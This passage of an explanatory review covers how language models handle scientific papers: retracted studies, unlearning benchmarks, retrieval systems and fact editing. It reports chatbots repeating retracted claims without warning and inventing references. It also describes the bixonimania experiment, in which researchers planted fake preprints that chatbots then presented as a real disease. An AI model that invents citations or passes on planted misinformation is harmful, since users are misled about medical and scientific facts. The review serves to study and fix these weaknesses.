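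Models are weak on terminology even when they can read the whole paper. A third of the researchers surveyed by Kleidermacher and Zou wanted more technical terms left in English. In one case, GPT-4o translated "edge coupling", an optics term, into French as *couplage par bord*, although French researchers more often write *couplage par la tranche*. A model trained on many such translations could learn vocabulary that specialists don't use. Google Translate did almost as well as GPT-4o on the study's reading quiz, so the quiz may not detect this kind of error.

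Translation quality also falls for the languages where translated text would be most useful. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate passages through other languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 with widely used languages and 89.9 with moderately common ones, but scores fell sharply for languages with little online text.

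The commercial models tested by Romanou and colleagues scored 14.5 points lower on local knowledge than on widely documented facts about the same regions. Translating English papers, even perfectly, would do little to close that gap because it would add no local findings.

Translated papers could make local findings harder to recall. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model usually gave the English version when the English and Turkmen facts conflicted. If a fertiliser recommendation from Iowa appeared in thousands of translated papers and the advice for a Tamil rice district appeared in only one local report, a model might give the Iowa advice in Tamil. Developers could reduce that risk by collecting the local reports first and giving them more weight than the translations.

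## Tests with retracted papers and attempts to make models forget them

Developers can fill a gap in coverage by adding text, but after a retraction they have to make the model stop relying on text it has already learned. Suppose a journal retracts a paper on superconducting films three years after publication. By then the training data may contain three copies of the paper and fifty later articles that repeat the critical temperature it reported. The retraction notice is only one short document, and it may give the paper's title but not its results.

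Data cleaning can remove the evidence that a paper was retracted. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* that some journals publish the retraction notice as a separate document with its own DOI, while others replace the article. A separate notice may be so short that a length filter deletes it. If the journal instead adds "RETRACTED" to the title, the marked and unmarked versions are nearly identical, so deduplication will keep only one, which may be the unmarked version.

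Other papers also keep repeating the withdrawn findings. Thelwall and colleagues cite studies showing that citations usually decline after a retraction but don't stop, and that most later citations are positive. *A systematic analysis of temporal trends, characteristics, and citations* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in stem-cell research.

A retracted finding may still be true, because journals also retract papers for reasons that don't necessarily affect the results, such as plagiarism, duplicate publication or breaches of ethics. An ideal answer would therefore mention the retraction and the reason for it, which a model cannot do if it has forgotten the paper.

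### What open models know about retractions

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 papers retracted before October 2023. These were among the retracted papers with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, so the models had an unusually good chance of having learned about the retractions. GPT-OSS-120B recognised 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B 19 (12%).

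Even the correct answers usually contained wrong details. For a paper on near-ambient superconductivity, Gemma 3's answer listed poor reproducibility and fabricated data as the reasons for the retraction. The journal's notice instead concerns the measurements, the data processing and the origin of the materials.

Thelwall also tested three models on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals, and they rarely wrongly described one as retracted. They did so 55 times when they had the full text and 28 times when they had only the title and abstract. Each test should have produced about 102,000 answers, but only about 49,000 were usable. Among those, the error rate was 0.11% with full text and 0.06% with only the title and abstract.

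This comparison may exaggerate how well models can tell retracted papers from sound ones, because the retracted papers were famous and most of the others were not. A fairer control would use sound papers that might easily be mistaken for retracted ones. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Konradin Metze and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 by giving 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt.

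On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers but about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, which suggests they were partly guessing from his reputation. By these averages, about 30% or more of the flagged papers were sound. When the researchers repeated the test on seven chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to vague warnings that a paper was worth checking.

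### Missing knowledge or a misleading prompt

The models in Thelwall's test may never have learned about most of the retractions, or the prompt may have failed to elicit what they had learned. The instruction was to answer "from its title and abstract", and many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the text, so the models apparently treated the question as a reading task. The prompt also left out the authors and the journal, which might have helped a model recall the case. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, so a poor prompt is a plausible cause.

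The correct answers show that the models had some relevant information. All three recognised the same 14 retractions. If each had chosen its papers independently, the expected number would be

161 × 0.180 × 0.155 × 0.118 ≈ 0.5

The most likely cause is that all three models had been trained on text about the same scandals, although they could also have responded to the same implausible claims in the abstracts. But all three described 125 of the papers as not retracted, so together they identified only 36 (22%) as retracted.

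Timing may explain a few of the failures. Thelwall allowed at least nine months between the retractions and the models' stated cutoffs. But in *LLMLagBench*, GPT-OSS-120B's scores on news questions dropped at September 2023, so the model may have learned little about the most recent retractions on the list.

Researchers could test the two explanations more directly, because the weights of these models are public. They could give a model a sentence containing a retracted paper's title, authors and journal, and measure the probability it assigns to "retracted" as a continuation. Comparing this probability with the one for equally controversial but sound papers would show whether the model had stored the retraction.

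### Retracted papers in chatbots' answers

Users usually ask about a subject or for an opinion of a paper, and expect a warning if there is a problem. They rarely ask whether a paper has been retracted. Thelwall and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini would give such warnings by having it rate the quality of 217 papers from their titles and abstracts, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. Most of the papers (73%) had an average score between three and four out of four.

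Some of the 217 papers had only corrections, formal expressions of concern or criticism elsewhere, but 173 had been retracted, so the total absence of warnings is still striking. The knowledge cutoff explains little of it, since only eight papers first drew serious criticism after that date.

Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive, including 13% that called the claim only partly true. Only 1.1% called it false. For 12 claims, all ten answers said the claim was true. The model accepted a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only evidence for it was a forged fossil and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

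The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Some of the claims may be true despite the retraction, and the model might agree just as often with plausible claims that nobody has published. The model was more cautious about well-known health controversies. For five claims, three of them about COVID-19, all ten answers expressed doubt or disagreement.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested three chatbots on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. In each question, they gave a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it.

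| Chatbot | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 74 | 46 or 47 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The questions asked for the retracted papers, so naming the right one, which the table's first column counts, was a good answer. The mistake was leaving out the retraction, which ChatGPT did in a little over a third of its 74 such answers and Grok 3 in more than half of its 69. DeepSeek avoided retracted papers only because it invented references instead. The study's table and text differ by one on how often ChatGPT mentioned a retraction.

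ChatGPT did much better here than GPT-4o-mini did in the quality ratings. One reason may be web search. In a control test with sound papers, ChatGPT supplied links to the articles, so it was probably searching at least some of the time. It also had to identify a particular study, and a paper's retraction status is more relevant to that task than to judging an abstract.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of search. Between June and September 2025, the researchers asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The first two questions were requests for an overview and relevant articles on the paper's subject, the third was a request for a summary of the paper, and the last two were about whether and why it had been retracted.

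| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers included in an overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The bottom three are tools for searching and summarising research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them use databases that don't regularly receive updates from PubMed or publishers. If so, those tools would return real papers without their current retraction status.

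Under the strict scoring, a tool got no credit for a paper if it gave a single wrong answer, and calling a study "controversial" counted as wrong. The study also did not compare the same model with search on and off, so it can't show how much search helped. Fifteen papers are too few to rank ChatGPT above Claude or Gemini, and all of these tools have since changed. But all three research tools failed, which is good evidence that a literature search alone does not protect users from retracted work.

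### An invented disease

Papers can also mislead chatbots before anyone withdraws them. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test whether language models would repeat it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, starting in early 2024.

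The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake. Their lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint stated, "This entire paper is made up". In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions put to the chatbots didn't name the disease.

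The dates suggest that this was mainly a failure of web search. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on May 6, after the chatbots' first reported answers, so those answers must have come from earlier material, such as the blog posts. A few months is also very little time to collect new text, train a model on it and release that model in a public product.

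The preprints could still have entered later training data. *Bixonimania* had a CC BY licence, which meets the Common Pile's licence rule. Its abstract uses ordinary scientific language to describe a randomised trial with fifty participants, and a collection that held only the abstract would have left out the warnings in the main text.

According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, the preprints also fooled three researchers in India, who cited them as real evidence in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. The journal later retracted their article. Once such an article is in a collection, removing the original preprints no longer removes the claim.

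### How unlearning works

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces chosen content. It would let a developer respond to a retraction without repeating pretraining. The developer prepares forget questions, whose answers the model should lose, and retain questions, whose answers it should keep. The training program then makes the following quantity as small as possible:

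objective = average log p(answer to a forget question) − λ × average log p(answer to a retain question)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the original answer, and λ sets how much weight goes to keeping other knowledge. The first part falls as the unwanted answers become less probable, and the second falls as the wanted ones become more probable.

A method called gradient difference optimizes this objective directly. Because log p has no lower limit, training can keep pushing an answer's probability towards zero long after the model has stopped giving that answer, and these weight changes can damage other knowledge.

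Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the push as the answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model:

strength of push = 2 ÷ (1 + (p₀ ÷ p)^β)

where p₀ is the answer's original probability and β controls how quickly the push weakens. It starts at 1. With β = 0.3, it falls to 0.22 once the answer is a thousand times less probable than before. Developers can add the same retain questions to NPO to protect other knowledge.

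### Unlearning scientific claims

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) introduces SciUnlearn, a benchmark that tests whether methods for making models forget a claim remove the claim itself or only the answers to particular questions. It covers 170 claims from computer science papers, 127 from medical papers and 141 from retracted papers. The papers come from Dolma, an open text collection that Ai2 built for its OLMo models.

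GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote up to eight questions about each, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, filling in a blank, and judging whether a reason explains a statement. Paul and colleagues divided the questions into two sets about the same claims. They trained a model to forget the answers in one set and then tested it on both. A model that had forgotten the claims themselves should do badly on both.

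The table shows the share of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning. MMLU is a four-option test of general knowledge.

| Model and claims | Method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions, same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, computer science | Gradient difference | 94.2% → 58.2% | 89.2% → 88.2% | 58.8 → 56.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, retracted | Gradient difference | 87.9% → 44.6% | 84.6% → 78.5% | 58.8 → 58.9 |
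| Llama 3 8B, retracted | Gradient difference | 84.6% → 67.9% | 76.2% → 75.4% | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, retracted | NPO with retain questions | 84.6% → 33.1% | 76.2% → 12.8% | 64.8 → 51.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, medical | NPO with retain questions | 71.9% → 26.7% | 56.5% → 15.4% | 64.8 → 47.3 |

In the first three rows, the models got many of the trained questions wrong but still answered most of the others correctly. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings without removing the underlying claim.

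Llama with NPO is an exception. For both retracted and medical claims, its scores fell on both sets of questions, and they fell again when Paul and colleagues swapped the sets. But its MMLU score also fell, to between 43 and 56 in these four runs. Guessing would give 25, so the run on retracted papers in the table lost about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which is too much damage for a developer to accept for the sake of 141 claims.

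Even these runs may not show real forgetting. A model that had forgotten a claim would guess and get roughly a third of the questions right, but Llama scored only 12.8%. When Paul and colleagues swapped the sets, Llama scored 1.8% on the trained questions but 96% on the retain questions about the same papers. It could evidently still follow the question formats, so it had probably learned to avoid the right answers.

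The question format also makes it less certain that the models retained the claims. In the published examples, each claim has one true statement and one false one. If one set contained mostly true statements and the other mostly false ones, a model that had learned to answer "false" every time would fail the first set and pass the second. OLMo's results on computer science fit this pattern. After gradient difference, it got 68 of the 101 trained true-or-false questions wrong and none of the 101 in the other set.

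It is also unclear how many of the claims the models had learned from the papers. Paul and colleagues found that OLMo gave much higher probabilities to the benchmark's answers than to answers about papers from 2025. But they had used OLMo to select benchmark questions that it could answer, which would raise those probabilities even for claims it had only inferred. For example, one computer science claim is that training a multilingual model only on English job titles improves its results in English and worsens them in other languages, which a model could guess without having read the paper.

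Paul and colleagues avoided the problem of fixed options in a small test, for which they wrote 50 open-ended questions about computer science claims. The average loss on OLMo's target answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59 after gradient difference, so the typical probability per token fell from about 25% to 7.5%. This suggests some effect beyond the trained wordings, but the test included no unrelated questions, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from general damage.

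Widely cited papers seem harder to unlearn. In most comparisons, papers had fewer citations when errors spread to both sets of questions than when they did not. Paul and colleagues suggest that highly cited claims appear in many other documents, so the model has learned them in more than one form. The evidence is tentative because they compared smoothed curves and reported no statistical test. If the pattern holds, unlearning will work worst on the most influential retracted papers.

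If a model forgot everything about the superconducting film, it could not warn a user that the paper had been retracted. It might also accept the retracted paper's critical temperature if a later article repeated it. Paul and colleagues tested whether models lost claims, but a useful correction would also teach models that the paper had been retracted.

### Filters, labels and checks

Developers can remove known retracted papers before training by comparing DOIs with the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes as a file. Paul and colleagues used the database to find retracted papers in Dolma, so the method works on a real training collection. In August 2024, Thelwall and colleagues combined it with Scopus records and got 56,705 distinct DOIs, including some papers with only expressions of concern. At 6,000 tokens each, these papers would contain about 340 million tokens, or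 0.04% of the science PDFs in *Olmo 3*'s mix, so removing them all would barely shrink the training data.

The benefit is less certain, because no study described here trained one model with retracted papers and another without them. A filter based on DOIs would miss preprints with different identifiers and files that have lost their DOI. Matching titles would catch some of these, but Thelwall and colleagues found databases that stored the same title with different hyphens or a garbled Greek letter. The filter would also leave in reviews that repeat a retracted paper's findings, and it can't remove papers that journals retract after training.

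Removing suspicious papers before a retraction is much harder. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) describes a language model designed to detect retracted biomedical articles and explain its decisions. General models are poor at a similar task. When Thelwall asked the three open models to look for clear errors in research methods, Gemma 3 reported them in 97% to 100% of the articles in each journal, so a filter based on such judgements would delete almost everything. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases.

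With status labels, retracted papers would be kept but marked as retracted. Yao and colleagues recommend training models to recognise the retraction markers that journals already put on papers. Models do respond to these markers when the input includes them. Thelwall's collection of sound articles accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" in the title, and models given the full text recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. GPT-4o-mini also gave average scores of only 1.01 and 1.13 out of four to two papers whose abstracts had been replaced by retraction notices.

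In both cases the label was in the model's input. A label in the training text might have much less effect, because the model would still learn to predict thousands of tokens of ordinary scientific prose after it. Developers may need to repeat the label near each main claim and in later papers that cite the finding. To compare these approaches, researchers could train models on invented papers with no label, a label in the title or labels throughout, then ask the models about the claims without mentioning the papers.

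The most promising option is to check papers for retractions when a user asks a question. After finding a paper, a tool can look up its DOI in the current Retraction Watch data, then exclude the paper or add a warning. This doesn't require changing the model's weights, and a retraction can take effect as soon as it enters the database. The lookup must be explicit, since the research tools that Labenbacher and colleagues tested found papers but often gave no warning.

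A lookup can't help when a model answers from stored knowledge, because the answer has no DOI to check. It can also miss a review that looks sound but relies on retracted studies, unless the tool also checks the review's references. And it depends on how quickly journals and preprint servers retract or withdraw papers. For example, the server withdrew *Bixonimania* on April 10, 2026, 23 months after posting it.

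## Comparisons of retraining with supplying papers at question time

Retrieval means finding documents when a user asks a question and placing them in the model's input. Looking up a paper's retraction status at that point is a small example. Retrieval lets a model use a paper from last week without changing its weights. Researchers have tested both retrieval and retraining on scientific papers, but seldom in the same experiment.

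### From a question to a cited answer

*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a retrieval system for the life sciences. Suppose a biologist asks how a mutation in the protein p53 changes a tumour's response to a drug. The system takes these steps:

1. **Index.** It relies on Europe PMC, a public search engine that already holds 40.7 million PubMed abstracts and 11.9 million full-text articles.
2. **Search.** A language model turns the question into as many as seven keyword queries, because some records use the protein's name, p53, and others the gene's name, TP53. Each query returns up to 50 papers.
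3. **Ranking.** A keyword formula called BM25 scores every paragraph, giving more credit for rare words from the question. Up to 16 paragraphs per paper go forward, always including the abstract.
4. **Reading.** The language model reads these paragraphs as numbered sentences and returns the numbers of the sentences that help to answer the question.
5. **Cited answer.** A second model writes the answer from those sentences and cites the papers they came from.

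Other systems build their own index by converting each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, then look for the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This can find relevant text that shares no words with the question, but the index is large. The index for OpenScholar, a system discussed below, takes up about 744 gigabytes.

A retrieval index is much faster to update than a model's weights, since a paper becomes available as soon as the index includes it. Answers based on retrieval are also easier to check, because the reader can open the cited paper. In their survey, Wang and colleagues compare retrieval with continued training and the editing of single facts. They rate retrieval as the only one of the three that handles large amounts of new text, allows precise control, needs little computing and works with closed models.

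Updating a search system takes little computing, but the system has to search and read again for every question. Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, tested a search system for magnetic materials, and their 216 answers with search used about 53 million tokens, or 245,000 each. Öncel and colleagues updated small models with 6 billion tokens of web text. Training takes roughly three times as much computing per token as reading, so for models of equal size, such an update would take about as much computing as 73,000 of these answers. A research group might never ask that many questions, but a popular chatbot would soon receive more.

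### How ScienceMeter compares the methods

*ScienceMeter* (2025) compares training on new papers with supplying them in the input, across ten fields ranging from computer science and medicine to political science and education. It uses 5,148 triplets, each with a paper from before the model's knowledge cutoff and two papers that cite it, one new and one later. For the main models, the new papers date from March to November 2024 and the later ones from the following two months.

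GPT-4o wrote two claims for each paper, one that the paper supports and one that it does not. For example, the supported claim for a new paper on language models in healthcare is that the models face serious challenges and persistent fairness problems in real healthcare tasks. The unsupported claim is that they perform equally well for all demographic groups.

In the judgement task, the model gets a claim and a paper's title and decides whether the paper supports every detail of the claim. For claims from later papers, it gets no title and decides only whether the claim is correct. In the writing task, it has to state the paper's main claim, or a claim about the subject of a later paper.

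An answer to a judgement question counts as "unknown" unless the model seems confident on at least two of three checks: it does not ask for more information, it gives the same answer to three rewordings, and GPT-4o considers its tone confident. The three measures are then:

preservation = earlier claims still right ÷ earlier claims right before the update

acquisition = new claims now right ÷ new claims unknown before the update

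projection = later claims now right ÷ later claims unknown before the update

Suppose the model was unsure about the healthcare claim before the update. If it now confidently answers that the paper supports the claim, this counts towards acquisition. A confident wrong answer is a distortion, and continued uncertainty is a loss. Preservation depends on whether the model still judges the earlier paper's claim correctly. Projection depends on whether it can judge a claim from a later paper it has not been given.

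The experiment tested five ways of adding the new papers:

- continued pretraining on their abstracts;
- training on abstracts and then on example questions and answers, called instruction tuning;
- training on the example questions first and the abstracts of the test papers afterwards;
- placing the new paper's abstract in the model's input;
- instruction tuning together with the abstract in the input.

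### What the comparison found

The main results are for computer science. Averaged over two models and both tasks, the best scores were 85.9% for preservation, 71.7% for acquisition and 37.7% for projection. No method led on all three. The table shows three of the methods on the judgement task, using Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (32 billion). Some scores are calculated from the published rates of distortion and loss.

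| Method | Model | Preservation | Acquisition | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 8 billion | 86.3% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Questions first, then abstracts | 8 billion | 59.0% | 64.2% | 44.9% |
| Abstract in the input | 8 billion | 68.6% | 43.2% | 48.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 32 billion | 89.5% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Questions first, then abstracts | 32 billion | 89.4% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
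| Abstract in the input | 32 billion | 99.1% | 57.7% | 35.3% |

For the larger model, supplying the abstract was clearly the best of these methods. *ScienceMeter* attributes this to the larger model's greater ability to use relevant text in its input and ignore the rest. The error rates fit that explanation: given the abstract, the smaller model was confidently wrong about 50.8% of the new claims, and the larger model about 3.3%. The smaller OLMo 2, with 7 billion weights, was also wrong more often (41.0%) than right (35.2%), so the gap is not just a difference between two model families.

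But the smaller model could evidently use the abstracts, since it succeeded in writing the new paper's main claim 84.4% of the time, slightly more often than the larger model (79.3%). Its judgements of claims were right only about half the time, as would be expected if it gave the same answer to supported and unsupported claims. It may therefore have had more trouble with the question format than with the abstract.

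The preservation scores for supplied abstracts are also misleading, because they do not measure forgetting. Supplying an abstract leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its old knowledge is available again once the abstract is removed. The test asked about an earlier paper while the input contained the abstract of a newer one. In the writing task, only 14.4% of the smaller model's correct answers and 42.9% of the larger model's stayed correct, probably because the models often restated the supplied abstract. A search engine given the earlier paper's title would normally find that paper rather than the newer one.

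Projection is the weakest of the three measures. The smaller model's percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 29 later claims. If so, the model, given the abstract, judged about 14 correctly and 11 incorrectly and was unsure about 4, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The claims are another source of error. PhD students found that 90.2% of a sample followed the rules, but when 43 authors checked claims about their own papers, they accepted only 29 of the 43 claims that their papers supposedly did not support.

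The design gave retrieval an important advantage by supplying the right abstract every time, so it did not test search. The training methods were fairly weak, since they used LoRA instead of full training and trained only on abstracts. Continued pretraining went through each abstract once, although models usually need to see a fact several times in training before they can recall it. Both main models have a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and newer models may make better use of either method.

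### Why some fields did worse

A further test applied instruction tuning to the smaller model in all ten fields. The model preserved 72% of its earlier knowledge in materials science and over 90% in political science. Projection ranged from 16.8% in materials science to 48.6% in education.

*ScienceMeter* suggests that knowledge is harder to preserve in fields that change quickly. It measures this volatility by the average number of citations to 1,000 recent papers, which ranges from 1.8 in political science to 7.2 in materials science. This average has a correlation of −0.71 with preservation and −0.74 with projection.

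With ten fields, a correlation of −0.71 is compatible with a true value from about −0.14 to −0.93. Citation counts are also a poor measure of how fast findings change. They depend on how many papers a field publishes and how long its reference lists are, and a paper can be cited often because its findings are widely accepted. Computer science and environmental science both average about 6.0 citations per paper, yet computer science had 86.3% preservation and environmental science was among the worst fields.

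The claims may be easier to guess in some fields. A reader with no knowledge of a particular education study can often tell which of two statements about teaching is more plausible, but has fewer clues when the claim is about how an alloy behaves at a certain temperature. This would also explain why education did so well on projection, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The study found little connection between acquisition and how often a field's specialised vocabulary appeared in an open pretraining collection. This is only weak evidence that coverage doesn't matter, because the tokens counted as specialised were the rarest ones in a sample of abstracts, and those for psychology include "Turkish", "league" and "February".

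### Systems that search the literature

OpenScholar, from Ai2 and the University of Washington, was an early large system for supplying papers to a model at question time. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), it searches 45 million open-access papers and cites a source for its claims. UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* reports that GPT-4o without OpenScholar invented citations 78% to 90% of the time, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as human experts'.

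Experts also rated its answers as more helpful than those written by other experts around 50% to 70% of the time, according to Nature Asia (2026). This was partly because its answers were longer. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that answers from the two versions tested averaged 706 and 1,447 words, against 424 for the human experts, and that the raters mainly valued the extra breadth and depth.

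Later systems are usually compared on citation F1, which combines two percentages. Recall is the share of statements needing a citation that have adequate support, and precision is the share of citations that are both relevant and necessary:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*EMBL AI Librarian* gives these scores on expert-written questions that require several papers:

| Model or system | Search method | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
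|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 70 billion weights | Its own index | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| PaperQA2 | Its own collection | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| GLM-5 | Keyword search of OpenScholar's papers | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5 | Librarian | 73.8 | 79.4 |

GLM-5, an open model with about ten times as many weights as the largest OpenScholar, did better with a plain keyword search of the same papers. Changing the search added another 6.8 and 10.9 points, so both the model and the search matter. Even in the best results, many statements lack proper support or have citations that don't help.

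The largest measured benefit of retrieval is on narrow factual questions. On 91 biology questions that require a paper's full text, GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% correctly from memory, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with Librarian. The team kept only questions whose source paper is available in full from Europe PMC, so Librarian could in principle find every answer. This may explain some of Librarian's lead of about eight questions over web search, but it can hardly explain the gap of more than 50 points between memory and either kind of search.

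Literature search doesn't help with every type of question. On questions that resemble lookups in biological databases, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 36.2% when it could use Librarian.

Some developers do not measure how well the search step works. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, 2026) reviewed 14 studies whose main subject was finding or recommending papers, and four reported no formal evaluation of whether the right papers came up. Simple search can miss many relevant papers. In *ScholarStack* (2026), a BM25 keyword search of 64,183 papers had a recall of 22% for the first result and 47% for the first five. When search returns only loosely related passages, the model may cite them anyway, a weakness that *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) acknowledges in its own system.

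### Memory, one search or many

Sun and Peng compared three ways for a model to answer how the magnetic moments are arranged in each of 18 materials. The model answered from memory, from the abstracts found by a single search, or as an agent that could search four databases repeatedly and read free full texts. A full answer includes the type of order and its propagation vector, which describes how the pattern repeats through the crystal. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for correctness, detail and citations.

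| Model | From memory | One search | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.679 | 0.701 | 0.853 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.828 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.805 | 0.710 | 0.831 |

The two models that scored best from memory had lower averages with a single search, though the difference is within the uncertainty. Abstracts usually state the type of magnetic order but not the vector. With one search, Sonnet 5 left the vector out of 85% of the orders it reported, compared with 32% from memory. Adding a quick search of abstracts to a strong model may therefore make it omit detail that it would have given from memory.

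Search did make citations more reliable. Of the orders that Sonnet 5 gave from memory and Sun and Peng could check, a quarter cited only titles that matched no paper in the databases. When a cited paper existed and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time from memory, 5% with one search and 7% with the full agent. Checking only that a paper exists, as most of Naser's audit did, would not detect these contradictions.

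The scores depend somewhat on choices that Sun and Peng made after reading the answers. Under the original rules, Sonnet 5 scored 0.529, 0.567 and 0.712, so the benefit of a single search was 0.04 instead of 0.13. The three methods ranked in the same order under both sets of rules.

### Gaps that search does not close

A retrieval system can find only what its index contains, so many gaps in training collections reappear at question time. Librarian has only the abstracts of many paywalled papers. Sun and Peng's agent reads only free full text and discards non-English papers, which would exclude much of the regional research described earlier. Adamidi and colleagues found that the field concentrates on biomedicine, and their review covers only studies in English.

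Indexes can also be out of date. A system with its own collection cannot retrieve a paper until its developers add it. Librarian avoids this delay by querying Europe PMC directly, but it still cannot find a paper until Europe PMC adds it. Retraction notices can also arrive late, as the failures of some research tools in the previous section suggest.

Searching can also stop too early. To save effort, Sun and Peng's agent stopped searching if, before it had recorded an answer, three searches in a row found nothing new. As a result, none of its six answers about one iridium compound cited the neutron study that had settled the question. An earlier version without the rule found the study in five of six attempts, using searches that did not name the material.

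### When documents disagree

A model can retrieve the right paper and still answer wrongly because it follows a different one. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on general questions with changing answers, such as who currently holds a record. To find the cause of a wrong answer, they first checked whether the search had returned the necessary documents. They then gave the model only those documents and, if it answered correctly, put the other search results back. If the model failed again, the other results had caused the error.

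For the two best systems, based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, most failures came after the search, and conflicting documents were the main cause. Conflicts between documents differ from conflicts between a document and the model's stored knowledge, though both can occur at once. A model whose stored knowledge still includes the old answer may be more likely to rely on an outdated page, but the experiment did not measure that.

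Always choosing the newest document is unreliable, because in real searches a recent page may repeat old information or answer a slightly different question. Hu and colleagues found that this rule would be enough to pass two existing benchmarks, because nearly all the misleading documents in them were older than the correct ones.

The rule is even less reliable in science, where a newer measurement is not always better. For one rhenium compound, Sun and Peng's answer key listed magnetic transitions at 45 and 20 kelvin, taken from an earlier neutron study. The agent usually relied on a 2025 study that put the main transition at 31 kelvin, and lost points for it. The agent may have been right and the answer key out of date. A good answer would give both results and explain why they differ.

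Sun and Peng also tested three materials for which later work had replaced an accepted description. The agent did better than memory at ranking the current description above the old one (0.64 against 0.33 out of 1), but no better than a single search (0.69). Three materials are too few to establish a rate for any method. Testing more would be useful, because recognising replaced findings is one of the main reasons to keep a model up to date.

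### Editing a single fact

A third approach changes one fact in the weights and tries to leave everything else alone. ROME, the best-known method, treats certain layers of the model as a lookup table. A vector k, representing the subject, goes in, and a vector v, which leads to the answer, comes out. To change a superconducting film's critical temperature from 39 to 36 kelvin, the method takes these steps:

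1. Find the layers that matter by scrambling the film's name in the input and restoring the model's internal signals one at a time until the old answer returns.
2. Calculate the output v* that would make the model answer "36".
3. Replace the layer's weights W with new weights W′ that give v* for this film and change other outputs as little as possible:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

Here k* is the input for the film, and K and V hold the inputs and outputs for other facts. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once.

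According to Wang and colleagues, researchers judge an edit on four properties. The film example shows what each would require:

| Property | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Answer "36 kelvin" to the original question |
| Generalisation | Give the same answer when the question is worded differently |
| Locality | Keep its answers about other films |
| Portability | Stop recommending the film for a device that runs at 38 kelvin |

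Portability, the ability to apply a new fact to indirect questions, is the hardest goal to achieve and, for a scientist, often the most important. Li and Goyal found that models rarely did this after further training, and edits can have similar limits. For instance, when researchers edited a model's definition of a concept, its answers about concrete examples changed little.

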